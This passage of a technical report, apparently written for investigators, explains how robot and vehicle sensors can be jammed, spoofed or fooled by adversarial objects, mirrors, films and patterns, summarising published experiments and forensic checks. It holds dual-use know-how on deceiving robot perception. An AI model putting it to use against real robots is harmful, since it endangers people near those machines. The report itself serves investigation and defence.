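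Random timing makes a carefully shaped false wall an unlikely explanation for an accident, but jamming is still possible. The lidar's data sheet may show whether the lidar has either protection. Both are meant to authenticate timed pulses, so they don't directly apply to a sensor that measures distance by triangulation.

### The cardboard wall

In the most direct demonstration on a cleaning robot, Suomalainen, Nilles and LaValle (2019), in *Virtual Reality for Robots*, tested whether contact alone, with no laser, could confine a Neato Botvac D5 vacuum to part of a room. One of them followed the robot and pressed a piece of cardboard against its bumper wherever an imaginary wall was supposed to stand.

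The robot mapped a smaller passable area than the room had. Its range finder still detected parts of the room beyond the imaginary wall, but the software marked them as impassable. According to a later account, *From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering* (LaValle, Center and colleagues, 2023), the robot reported that it had finished cleaning.

This was a single demonstration, and it caused no accident. But it shows that a person without equipment or technical knowledge can give a robot a false map, and that a second sensor doesn't help if the software lets the bumper's reading override it. However, the person has to stay within arm's reach of the robot, and pressing the bumper can only add obstacles to the map, not hide a staircase.

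A bumper is easy to fool because it has only two readings, contact and no contact, so a wall, a chair leg and a hand all produce the same reading. A false contact reading may matter near a drop, because a vacuum normally backs away briefly after a bump, and the Create 3 can't detect a drop behind it.

### Wheel encoders and inertial sensors

Suomalainen and colleagues mention a car-testing treadmill as a way to spoof wheel encoders, and LaValle and colleagues suggest raising the robot on a rack so that its wheels turn in the air. Lifting a home robot vacuum would normally trigger the sensors that detect a hanging wheel. Holding the robot back while its wheels spin could avoid this, but the inertial sensor would register no matching acceleration.

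An inertial sensor contains tiny vibrating parts, and sound at the right pitch can shake them and produce false readings. Suomalainen and colleagues cite experiments on drones and standalone accelerometers in which sound disturbed the sensors or controlled their output. Those results don't establish that the method would work on a moving vacuum, where the sound must pass through the casing and the motor and brushes also vibrate. LaValle and colleagues rank mechanical sensors inside the body as the hardest to spoof, so their readings are a good standard for checking the lidar.

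### The traces spoofing leaves

A single spoofed reading may look ordinary. Yoshida and colleagues say that false lidar points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones if one examines only the points. Finding evidence of spoofing therefore requires comparing them with something else.

Medici, LaValle and Sakçak (2025), in *Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents*, call a set of readings plausible if at least one position of the robot could explain all of them. Plausible readings create an illusion if that position isn't the real one. Suppose a robot measures its distance from three pillars at $(0,0)$, $(10,0)$ and $(0,10)$, in metres. If it stands at $(3,4)$, the distances are 5.0, 8.1 and 6.7 m. Each distance puts the robot somewhere on a circle around that pillar, and the three circles meet at $(3,4)$. If an attacker changes only the first distance, to 6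 m, the circles no longer share a point, so no position fits the readings. To keep the readings plausible, the attacker would also have to change at least one other distance so that all three circles meet at a new point.

Comparing a cleaning robot's sensors may reveal a conflict between them. If the wheels and inertial sensor both indicate that the robot moved 30 cm but scan matching gives 80 cm, the lidar data are suspect. If the lidar and inertial sensor agree and the wheels don't, the wheels probably slipped. A gradual shift may be too small to notice between two scans, so finding it requires statistical tests over a longer stretch of the record. Sensors at different heights offer another comparison. A false wall might appear in a scrubber's lower lidar but not in the upper one, while the depth camera shows empty floor.

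A false obstacle may also stay at the same distance as the robot drives towards it. After the robot drives a metre towards a bench two metres ahead, the bench is one metre away, but a false echo with a constant delay would still appear two metres away. A person walking away at the robot's speed would produce the same distances, so the investigator needs a camera image or a witness to rule that out. False points also tend to lie within one range of angles, facing the source. In the SLAMSpoof simulations, this range was 80 degrees wide.

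The finished map may still show the conflict after the individual scans are gone. If the position estimate shifted partway through a run, the map may show the same wall twice, with a gap equal to the shift. In the cardboard experiment, the map contained areas that the range finder had detected but the robot had marked as impassable. An added obstacle may appear on the map as a blocked patch of floor that the robot crossed on earlier and later runs.

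None of these conflicts proves that anyone acted deliberately, because glass doors and mirrors also give lidar false distances, and someone may have moved a real obstacle between runs. But a mirror that hasn't moved should produce the same false wall on every run, so the investigator should compare the accident records with earlier ones from the same spot.

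## How adversarial objects fool a perception model

When an adversarial object fools a robot, the camera image is correct and the error arises in the perception model. The model computes a score for each possible label, such as "cable", "shoe" or "clear floor", and outputs the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model labels a large set of example images correctly. This doesn't guarantee correct labels for images unlike those examples, and an attacker can search for one that the model mislabels.

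### The worst small change to an image

The standard way to write this search is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; J(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The loss $J$ rises as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the image, and the condition under "max" limits the change in each pixel to at most $\epsilon$. The attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts $\theta$ to lower it.

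*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a fast approximate solution, $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss. The attack changes every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.

A toy recogniser shows why changes this small can matter. It takes a greyscale image of 100 × 100 pixels, with values from 0 to 255, multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "cable" and a negative total means "clear floor". Half the weights are +0.0005 and half are −0.0005. Suppose the total for an image of a cable is $s = 6$. The usual conversion, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, gives a 99.8% probability of a cable.

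Now darken every pixel that has a positive weight by two levels, and brighten every pixel that has a negative weight by two. Each change lowers the score by only 0.001, and a person would see no difference. But there are 10,000 pixels:

$$6 - 10{,}000 \times 2 \times 0.0005 = -4$$

The probability of a cable drops to 1.8%, and the label becomes "clear floor". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by about 0.1, so ordinary camera noise rarely has this effect. A patch makes larger changes to fewer pixels. Altering 500 pixels, or 5% of the image, by an average of 40 levels in the right directions also lowers the score by 10.

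Goodfellow and colleagues saw this in a real linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although they allowed each pixel to change by a quarter of its range. They argued that deep networks fail in the same way because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts this with measurements showing that networks are less linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. The toy example shows how small changes add up, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

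### From an image file to an object in a room

A third party can't edit the robot's images, only the things in front of its camera. The same object then produces a different image from every position and in every light. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by averaging over many views:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y^* \mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\, t(x))\big]$$

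The original surface of the object is $x$ and the altered one is $x'$. Each $t$ is one view of the object, with a particular angle, distance, lighting and amount of camera noise, and $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}$ is the average over the range $T$ of such views. The first term rewards a surface if the model gives the attacker's chosen label $y^*$ a high probability on average. Because of the logarithm, a surface that fails completely in even a few views scores badly. The second term penalizes looking different from the original object, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty.

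The team 3D-printed a turtle with a surface designed to make an image classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, a turtle twice and some other object 16 times. A baseball designed to be labelled an espresso was labelled as one in 59 of 100 photographs. But the researchers had full access to the classifier. Someone attacking a commercial vacuum would normally have to design the object on a different model and hope that it also fools the vacuum's model.

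### What a fooled recogniser could miss

A robot vacuum usually recognises obstacles with a single camera, according to *Our Robot Vacuum Tests*, though expensive models often combine several sensors. *Matching Multiple Perspectives for Efficient Representation Learning* (2022) describes a training set for one such recogniser that covers 12 kinds of household object, including cables, socks, shoes and pet waste. A wrong label matters less if another sensor also detects the object.

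A cable is the easiest of these to miss. A lidar that scans a single layer misses low objects, which is why the robot in *Indoor Obstacle Discovery on Reflective Ground via Monocular Camera* (2024) looked for them with a camera. If the recogniser labels the cable as floor, the vacuum may drive over it. A sleeping pet or a person's foot is larger, so a depth camera may detect it whatever the label, and if it doesn't, the bumper will. Labelling a pet as furniture can still do harm if the software keeps the vacuum farther from pets than from furniture.

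A robot vacuum's cliff sensors don't use the perception model, so fooling the model about a stair edge is not enough to send the robot down the stairs. If the model mistakes a harmless mark for an obstacle, the robot stops or goes round it.

Larger machines may use different sensors for different tasks. The research scrubber in *Robot Perception of Static and Dynamic Objects with an Autonomous Floor Scrubber* (2020) detects people with two lidars and a depth camera, and uses a stereo camera and a second depth camera to detect dirt and objects on the floor. A printed pattern barely changes the distances a lidar measures, so it would be a poor way to hide a shopper from that machine.

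### Why patches are unreliable on a moving robot

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) attached printed patches to seven objects, including a book, a laptop and a stop sign, and took about 305 photographs of each. They designed the patches using the same classifier they tested. The table gives the share of photographs in which the patch produced the intended wrong label.

| Distance | Within 15° of head-on | 15° to 45° | Over 45° |
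|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | Not reported |

The overall rate was 45%. The 66.9% rate doesn't fit the pattern, but there were only seven objects, so one or two that were easy to misclassify might explain it.

A vacuum's low camera gives it a worse view of anything lying flat. A camera 8 cm above the floor sees a mark half a metre away at 81° from head-on, so a mark 20 cm long looks about 3 cm tall. From 60 cm, the camera height in the *Indoor Obstacle Discovery* tests, the same mark is 40° from head-on and looks about 15 cm tall. A pattern on the floor is therefore a more plausible threat to a scrubber with a high camera than to a vacuum. A vacuum would get a better view of a pattern on a wall or the side of a box.

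The robot's movement and the lighting change the image from frame to frame. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) adds that an adversarial patch must work despite the camera's automatic exposure. A vacuum with its own lamp also lights the patch differently as it approaches. Printing the patch introduces further errors. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that 99% of pixels differed between digital patches and their printed versions, though that figure counts even the slightest difference.

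The loss of effectiveness varies between experiments. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports erratic performance across distances and attributes it partly to room light and losses in the camera. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) tested patterned three-dimensional objects against models that steer robots from camera images, and found the attack only slightly less effective with real objects than in simulation.

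### Phantom Menace: eight attacks on robot arms

Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, without a separate recogniser. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, tested four such models against six attacks on cameras and two on microphones.

The researchers first recorded or modelled the effect of each attack and reproduced it in a simulator at three strengths. They then tested the most effective settings on a real robot arm with two cameras and a microphone. The arm's task was to pick up a block and put it down elsewhere, and each model had ten attempts under each attack. The table adds up the four models' results and classifies the attacks by this report's definitions.

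| Attack | Effect | Kind | Tasks completed out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 33 |
| Laser blinding | Saturates the camera | Jamming | 0 |
| Electromagnetic truncation | Joins parts of different frames | Spoofing | 0 |
| Ultrasound blur | Misleads the image stabiliser | Spoofing | 1 |
| Light projection | Adds a projected picture | Spoofing or adversarial example | 2 |
| Laser colour stripes | Adds coloured bands | Spoofing | 3 |
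| Electromagnetic colour stripes | Falsifies colours in bands | Spoofing | 6 |
| Voice jamming | Drowns out the instruction | Jamming | 10 |
| Voice spoofing | Adds a false instruction | Spoofing | 21 |

Of the eight attacks, only light projection can count as an adversarial example, and only when the attacker projects a picture onto the scene, for example onto a wall. The camera then correctly records a wall with a picture on it, and any error arises in the model. If the projector shines into the lens instead, the camera records something that isn't in the room. The electromagnetic attacks loosely fit the term "spoofing", since they disturb the image on its way from the camera to the processor. Lu and colleagues contrast all eight attacks with adversarial objects, which an attacker can't switch on and off.

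For some models, the real arm did far worse than the simulation, although the paper describes the two sets of results as closely matching. Under the strongest simulated light projection, the model pi0 completed 77% to 98% of its tasks, depending on the task set, but on the real arm it completed one in ten. Simulated success rates may therefore understate the danger to a physical robot. Failures on the arm included dropped objects and collisions. A cleaning robot with a separate map and planner has more chances to detect a bad image, so these rates don't apply to it directly.

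The defence was adversarial training, which mixes attacked examples into the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues had used it to cut one digit classifier's error rate on adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Lu and colleagues used training data that was 30% attacked images. In simulation, this raised the success rate of the weakest model, OpenVLA, from 0% to 67% on one set of tasks under medium ultrasound blur, but lowered it by about three percentage points when there was no attack. It hardly helped OpenVLA against light projection, where the success rate rose from 26% to 28% on one task set and fell from 14% to 12% on another. The models were tested on the same attacks they were trained on, so the results don't show how they would cope with an unfamiliar one.

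### Tests on commercial products

In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system. The broadest test since then, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, for the NDSS 2025 security conference), suggests that such successes are the exception. Wang, Xie and colleagues drove four recent car models past stop and speed-limit signs carrying patches meant to hide the signs. They reproduced the three published methods that had looked most likely to transfer to other systems and designed each patch on two research models.

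Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, method and research model, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two worked in all three, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for attacks transferred between research models. The reported rates also predicted poorly which attacks would work on the cars. The method with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one with a rate of 18.9% produced one of the two successes.

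Memory may partly explain this resistance. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for one second, and it was still there a minute after the researchers hid the sign. To fool such a car, a patch must hide the sign at every moment when the car could detect it. But the fourth car had no such memory and also resisted every patch, so memory can't be the whole explanation.

A cleaning robot that keeps recognised obstacles on its map would have a similar advantage. The vacuum in *Matching Multiple Perspectives* may see the same object 3 to 20 times in one run. Suppose a patch works in half of all sightings, independently each time. Over three sightings, a patch meant to hide a real object works every time with a probability of $0.5^3$, or 12.5%, but a patch meant to create a false obstacle works at least once with a probability of 87.5%. A patch tends to have the same effect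 in neighbouring views, so the real gap is probably smaller. Even so, on a robot with such a map, a patch is a better explanation for an unnecessary stop than for an object missed during a whole run.

Commercial products can also be highly vulnerable. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) used patterns printed on umbrellas to attack drones that follow a person. Such a drone keeps its distance by keeping the person the same size in the image. The pattern makes the tracking model track only a small part of the umbrella, so the drone moves closer. In ten flights with each of three commercial drones, the umbrella caused the HoverAir to crash eight times, the DJI Neo six times and the DJI Mini 4 Pro not at all. Only one of the patterns worked on the commercial drones.

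On two research models that the team knew in full, the complete method reached crash distance every time. That 100% rate is not directly comparable with the commercial rates, because a person carried the research drone forward by hand instead of letting it fly. The starting distances also differed, at about 2 m for the two drones that crashed and 12 m for the one that didn't. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that success rates mean little unless they are reported with what the attacker knew and was trying to achieve. An investigator can infer almost nothing about one product from a published rate for another, and the only useful test is on the same robot model with the same software version.

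### Backdoors planted during training

A backdoor is a hidden response that someone builds into a model during training. The model behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular sticker, and then gives the output the attacker chose. An adversarial object exploits a weakness that nobody planted, and the attacker needs access only to the robot's surroundings.

Planting a backdoor requires access to the training data or to the model before it reaches the robot. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* (2024) notes that backdoors in navigation models work when the attacker can distribute a compromised model to its victims. A passer-by can't do that, but an insider at the robot's maker or a model supplier might. Someone other than the attacker could later show the robot the trigger, even by accident if it is a common object. The trigger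 needs no special pattern, so looking at it may not reveal the backdoor.

### The traces an adversarial object leaves

The raw sensor data look normal. The camera frame is sharp and well exposed, the lidar and wheel data match on the robot's movement, and a person looking at the frame can see the cable that the model missed. The fault first appears in the model's output, so the investigator needs both the image and the label the software gave it. Depth camera data may also conflict with that label, for example by showing a solid object where the model detected clear floor.

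A confident label is no evidence that the model was working properly. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, one digit classifier misread almost every altered image, with an average confidence of 79%.

The wrong label also applies only to one object or its immediate surroundings, while the rest of the frame keeps its correct labels. The error should stop when the investigator removes the suspicious object and return when the object is put back. The investigator can also move the object and check whether the error moves with it. In simulations for *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), moving a patch to another object, without changing its pattern, shifted the disruption of a robot's task to that object. Printed versions also disrupted real robots.

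In these checks, the robot should repeat its original approach several times, along the same path, in the same light and with the same software. According to Yuan and Zhang's figures, a patch that worked head-on from under a metre could fail almost every time from the side, so one failed repetition doesn't rule an object out.

The object will often be gone, because whoever left it took it away or a cleaner threw it out, and a stored image may be the only record of it. Witnesses may not have noticed anything odd either; when Xie and colleagues showed their umbrella designs to 200 people, only 5.9% found the attack pattern suspicious. If the object survives and the error recurs when it is put back, this shows that the object caused the error, but not that anyone designed it to, since an ordinary rug or shadow can fool the same model just as consistently.

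## Telling jamming, spoofing and adversarial objects apart

Jamming, spoofing and an adversarial object can each make a scrubber hit the same display stand. They differ in where the information first went wrong, so an investigator who suspects an attack should ask three questions about every sensor the robot was relying on:

1. Did the sensor still deliver usable data?
2. Did the data match the physical scene?
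3. Did the software interpret true data wrongly?

The table shows the usual answers. An adversarial object here means any physical object or pattern that works as an adversarial example.

| | Jamming | Spoofing | Adversarial object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable data? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Match with the scene? | Nothing to compare | No | Yes |
| True data misread? | No true data to misread | No | Yes |
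| Access needed | Line of sight to the sensor, or touch | Line of sight, touch, or a spot beside the route | A spot in the camera's view |
| How long it lasts | While the source is on | While the false signal lasts, though a position error can outlast it | While the object is in view |
| Left behind | Usually nothing | Usually nothing, unless the attacker used a prop | The object, until someone removes it |

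"Usable" refers to what the data contain. A jammed lidar may send a full set of points on time, but random distances carry no information about the room. Jamming can also fit the definition of spoofing, as when some of the ultrasonic sensors described earlier registered noise as an echo from within 10 cm. Xu and colleagues separate the two by how much control the attacker has: jamming crudely blocks the data, while spoofing lets the attacker modify the reading. By that test the ultrasonic case is jamming, because the person making the noise can't choose the distance.

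To check the data against the scene, the investigator needs the raw sensor data and some independent knowledge of the room, such as security footage. If only the robot's finished map survives, a phantom obstacle on it could come from false lidar points or from a model that misread a good image, so the investigator can't use the questions to tell spoofing from an adversarial object.

### Missing data without jamming

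A gap in the data is weak evidence of jamming, because dark or mirrored surfaces can also cause one. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) reports that almost no points came back from part of a target covered with black cloth that absorbs more than 95% of a lidar's infrared light. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) hid a traffic cone from a lidar with a mirror that sent the beams elsewhere. In both cases the lidar was working and the rest of the scan was sound. Neither case fits the three labels neatly, but spoofing is the closest if the robot's software treats the gap as free floor. The investigator should look for a dark or shiny object where the points are missing, which may just be ordinary furniture such as a black sofa.

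An attack on the model can also resemble a sensor failure. Xia, Gao and Shi, in an abstract in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), describe adversarial inputs that make a detector process phantom objects as well as real ones, which delays its results too long for real-time use. A scrubber moving at one metre per second covers half a metre during a half-second delay, and its movements might look as though the camera had cut out. The images would still have arrived on time, so the investigator should compare when each image arrived with when the model produced its output.

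### MirrorDrift: a moving mirror

A mirror beside the route can give a lidar false points without adding any light. The pulse bounces off the mirror, hits an object and returns the same way, but the software assumes that it travelled in a straight line. Yahia and colleagues give the distance it reports as

$$d = d_{LM} + d_{MS}$$

The lidar and the mirror are $d_{LM}$ apart, and the object stands a further $d_{MS}$ from the mirror. If the mirror is two metres from the lidar and a pillar is three metres from the mirror, the software places a pillar five metres from the lidar, behind the mirror.

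In *MirrorDrift*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) swung such a mirror from side to side. When the mirror turns by an angle $\Delta\theta$ between two scans, a phantom point at range $r$ moves by $2r\sin(\Delta\theta)$, so a one-degree turn moves a point five metres away by about 17 cm. Scan matching attributes part of that movement to the robot, as it does with a gradually sliding false wall.

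The team tested this outdoors with an electric wheelchair carrying a Hesai AT128, a lidar with pulse fingerprinting. They moved an ordinary full-length mirror by hand because wind made their motorised version unstable. The position errors were 6.03 m, 4.77 m and 3.46 m with three localisation programs, even though two of them also used an inertial sensor. Fingerprinting couldn't help because the mirror reflected the lidar's own pulses.

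*Spoofing* is the best label for the mirror's effect, because the lidar delivered usable data that showed surfaces where there were none. A mirror also hides whatever is behind it, which resembles jamming, but this effect was much smaller when Nagata and colleagues separated the two in simulation. With the program KISS-ICP, the hidden points alone caused an error of 0.19 m, and the phantom points alone caused an error of 3.26 m.

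Researchers disagree about the label because many reserve "spoofing" for injected signals. *MirrorDrift* presents its method as an alternative to spoofing for that reason. Yahia and colleagues use the terms inconsistently within one paper. They call their own mirror attack spoofing and describe it as "a form of physical-world adversarial example", but also contrast it with "spoofing or jamming attacks". The title of their 2026 conference version avoids the dispute by referring to "mirror-induced perception failures".

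*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason for treating mirrors separately from adversarial objects. Attackers design an adversarial object to fool a particular kind of model, whereas a mirror falsifies positions in the raw measurements, so the false positions reach every program that uses those measurements. A cleaning robot with no perception model could therefore still stop for a phantom obstacle.

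Mirrors can also spoof a lidar, even one with fingerprinting, so an investigator should search for mirrors and people carrying them as well as electronic devices. The area close to the route matters most, because in the simulations the number of phantom points fell with distance, and beyond three metres careful placement of the mirror was little better than random placement. As with laser spoofing, the attacker needs to know the route in advance.

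The investigator should preserve the raw scans, including the strength of each return, and the wheel data, which a mirror doesn't affect. MirrorGuard, a program for removing phantoms, uses return strength to identify them. It looks for points that lie behind a flat surface and within its outline as seen from the lidar, where an opaque mirror would block any direct return, and checks whether their returns are unusually weak. A mirror that reflects a share $\rho$ of the light reduces the return to $\rho^2$ of its normal strength, because the pulse meets the mirror twice, so a mirror reflecting 80% leaves 64%. On nine recordings of a real attack, the program removed 96% of the phantom vehicle's points, and 98% of the points it removed were phantom. But it assumes a stationary mirror, so for a case like *MirrorDrift* the investigator would need a lidar specialist who can reconstruct the reflections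 scan by scan.

### Illusion of Depth: stripes in front of a stereo camera

A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions. Its software finds the same point in both and measures the offset $x$ between its two positions. The distance to that point is $fb/x$, as in the triangulation sensor described earlier, with $b$ now the spacing between the two cameras. A repeating pattern makes the matching ambiguous. If $fb$ is 60 pixel-metres, a striped box 3 m away gives an offset of 20 pixels. If the stripes repeat every five pixels, offsets of 15 and 25 pixels match almost equally well, so the box could appear to be 4 m or 2.4 m away.

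In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) exploited this weakness with plain repeating patterns, without a machine-learning attack. They attribute it to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated, both of which can affect which match the software selects. On the ZED2, a commercial camera, obstacles appeared up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer than they were. The effect also occurred on an Intel RealSense D435, with two conventional matching algorithms and with three deep-learning models. In a driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking.

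This case belongs with *adversarial objects*, because raw sensor data means the images as recorded, and the error lies in their interpretation. Both images are correct, since the stripes really are on the box. An investigator who treated the camera's distance readings as the data would classify the case as spoofing, because those readings are false. The case fits the strict definition of an adversarial object only when a trained model calculates the distance. A conventional matching algorithm has no training to exploit, so "adversarial" is then a loose description.

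It is also unclear how much design the pattern needs. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a patch that simply repeated a pattern had almost no effect: the estimated distance was 7.1 m and the true distance was 7 m. The researchers therefore optimised the pattern by computer, which makes it an adversarial patch in the ordinary sense. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) uses an intermediate method that selects general features, such as repeated blocks and hollow shapes, without computing individual pixels. The different results may come from the spacing of the patterns or from the software under test, so an investigator can't assume that a striped surface would fool a given robot.

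An investigator who calls this spoofing would look for a device or a person with a light, when the cause may be a fence. Sara Rampazzi, who led the *Illusion of Depth* research, says in the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) that such errors "can also happen naturally". Unlike stripes, a computer-optimised pattern is some evidence of intent.

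Investigators should start with the surface whose distance was wrong and consider whether a projector could have shone a pattern on it, since the researchers also projected their pattern onto a vehicle. They need to preserve both original images and the camera's calibration and software version, because a distance map alone doesn't show which points the software paired. A specialist in stereo vision can use the images to check whether the true and reported offsets differ by roughly a whole number of stripes. An expert who knows only object recognition might find nothing wrong, since the recogniser may have labelled the box correctly.

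### Film over the sensor

Calipari, Kühr and colleagues (VehicleSec 2026) used a film that bends light by a fixed angle to alter what a lidar and a camera detected. They tested it in the laboratory and on an autonomous research vehicle. A 20° shift seriously disrupted lidar odometry and lane detection. It barely lowered object detectors' confidence, but the objects appeared in the wrong positions.

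On a scrubber, a 20° shift would make a pillar three metres away appear about one metre from its true position. If the film rotated the whole view evenly, a program that compares only successive scans would register straight driving as driving 20° off course. After five metres, the robot's estimated position would be 1.7 m to one side of its actual path.

Covering a sensor with this film is *spoofing*, because the data remain usable but the directions are false. Covering it with opaque tape would be jamming. The researchers treat perspective shifts as a new class of attack, distinct from injecting signals and from changing the surroundings. Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker has to touch the sensor, so others might prefer to call it hardware tampering.

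For an investigator, it matters more that someone touched the robot than what the attack is called. A film on a sensor causes an error that travels with the robot from room to room, whereas a mirror affects it only near one spot. The investigator should therefore search the robot first, before anyone wipes its sensors or sends it for repair. They should photograph the sensor windows, keep any film for fingerprints, and find out who could reach the robot while it was parked or charging. A forensic examiner should see the robot before an optical engineer measures how far the film bends light. If no film is found, the data alone may not show whether there was one or the sensor was knocked out of alignment, because both could produce a similar constant error.

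In the records, the film may show up as a constant angle between the direction the wheels drove the robot and the direction the lidar shows it moving.

### Combined attacks

Light aimed at a camera can produce false data and also steer the model's output. *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes laser attacks that create misleading patterns in a vehicle camera's images. A pattern that exists only in the image is false data, so the attack is spoofing. If the attacker chose the pattern to produce a particular wrong label, it is also an adversarial example. If the same laser is bright enough to saturate the image, it jams the camera.

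An investigator can separate the first two effects by testing the model on the same scene with an ordinary patch of glare of the same size and brightness. If the model still fails, the false light alone may explain the error. If it fails only with the original pattern, the shape of the pattern mattered, and the investigator needs a machine-learning expert as well as an optics expert. Both experts will need the original frame and the exact version of the model.

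*DoubleStar* (2021) shows a similar combination on stereo cameras. The researchers shone two lights at the camera so that a different one looked brighter in each image. The software matched the two bright spots as one object and calculated a false obstacle close by. Strong light also produced orbs of glare in the images, which the software matched in the same way. The same set of lights can therefore count as an adversarial object when the software matches the lamps, which are real objects in the room, or as spoofing when it matches the glare.

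An attack on one sensor can corrupt the output of another. Xu and colleagues describe how false motion readings make a camera's stabiliser correct for movement that never happened. This blurs the image, and the model misclassifies what is in it. Someone who examined only the camera and the model might blame an unusual object in the room, although the attack was on the inertial sensor.

An attacker could also attack different sensors in different ways, for example by jamming a scrubber's lidar and leaving an adversarial patch for its camera. Matching phantoms in both sensors would be harder to detect, because the robot's software would treat their agreement as confirmation. The investigator should therefore answer the three questions for each sensor separately and note when each one first went wrong. A single label for the whole accident could hide that it involved two people, or one person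 and an ordinary fault.

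## When a false reading leads to an accident

A scrubber that detects a bench where there is none may slow down, plan a detour and carry on cleaning. The error causes an accident only if it persists through every later stage of the software and makes the robot move wrongly in a place where that does harm. Most of the experiments described so far measure only a wrong label, a missing object or an error in a calculated path.

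*How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones. For each kind of attack, a graph traces how the physical attack causes errors in the software and then a consequence such as a collision. Links in the graph can have conditions, such as the software giving the lidar more weight than the camera when it combines their data. If a condition isn't met, the error goes no further by that route.

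### Precision, continuity and intensity

Whether an error gets through depends largely on three properties, which the review rates as follows.

| Property | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | The attacker doesn't control the error | The attacker aims for a particular error, with considerable uncertainty | The attacker controls the error exactly and reliably |
| Continuity | The error lasts for one frame | It affects several frames, but not consistently | It appears in every frame |
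| Intensity | It is invisible or looks like an ordinary fault | It is noticeable but has limited effect | It clearly exceeds an ordinary fault |

Flooding a lidar with random points takes little precision but changes its readings a lot. Making a false wall slide slowly sideways takes high precision and an uninterrupted attack, but each step changes the readings only slightly, so the software may accept the wall as real.

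Sustaining a false reading matters most when an attacker wants to hide an object. Suppose a scrubber moving at one metre per second can detect a bench from five metres away and needs 0.8 m to stop. The attack then has to hide the bench for 4.2 seconds, or 42 frames at ten frames per second. If it succeeds in 90% of frames, independently each time, and one correct frame is enough to stop the robot, the chance of hiding the bench in all 42 is $0.9^{42}$, or about 1.2%. The true chance would be higher because failures tend to cluster in practice and the software may wait for several detections before it reacts, but a 90% success rate per frame is still far from a 90% chance of a collision.

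The ratings are based on judgement. Two experts drew each graph by hand, and 15 security researchers then each checked a graph for a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on every measure of correctness, but only 53% approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty. The graphs therefore identify the possible routes well but are a poor guide to how likely each one is.

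### The fake car that triggers braking

The review's worked example is a lidar attack that makes a driverless car brake for a vehicle that isn't there. The false lidar points can trigger the brakes in two ways.

A false reading can lead directly to an accident if the object detector finds a car just ahead and the planner brakes hard. The attacker has to fake a car at close range, which Zhang and colleagues consider difficult within about five metres on modern lidars. A real car that close returns a dense cloud of points, which the attacker would have to imitate.

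The other route starts with a false car further away that appears to move. Tracking software links its positions from frame to frame and can fill gaps, which raises continuity from medium to high. Prediction software then extrapolates the movement and predicts that the false car will soon cross the real one's path, so the planner brakes to avoid a collision. The attacker has to keep the movement consistent over several frames but no longer has to imitate a close object.

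If a cleaning robot uses only an occupancy grid, the direct route from a false reading to an accident is easier, because the robot marks a square as occupied whether or not the points look like a car. The indirect route doesn't exist, because the robot has no prediction stage. But a false reading usually causes only a harmless stop.

Real software also contains safeguards that research set-ups leave out. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, smooths an object's path before predicting where it will go, and may skip the prediction if the object is moving too slowly. One published attack used small errors to make a parked car seem about to move. According to Zhang and colleagues, this attack would fail against Apollo because the system would make no prediction for a stationary car. The traffic-sign patches that worked on research models rarely worked on commercial cars, which is another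 reason to test the complete product.

Later stages can also make an error worse. Zhang and colleagues used recorded driving data and shifted a car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre. In one case, the software detected another vehicle correctly but then predicted that it would accelerate towards the car. The test shows that an error can grow in this way, but the software wasn't driving the car, so the error didn't cause any braking or a crash.

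### Sensor fusion as a barrier

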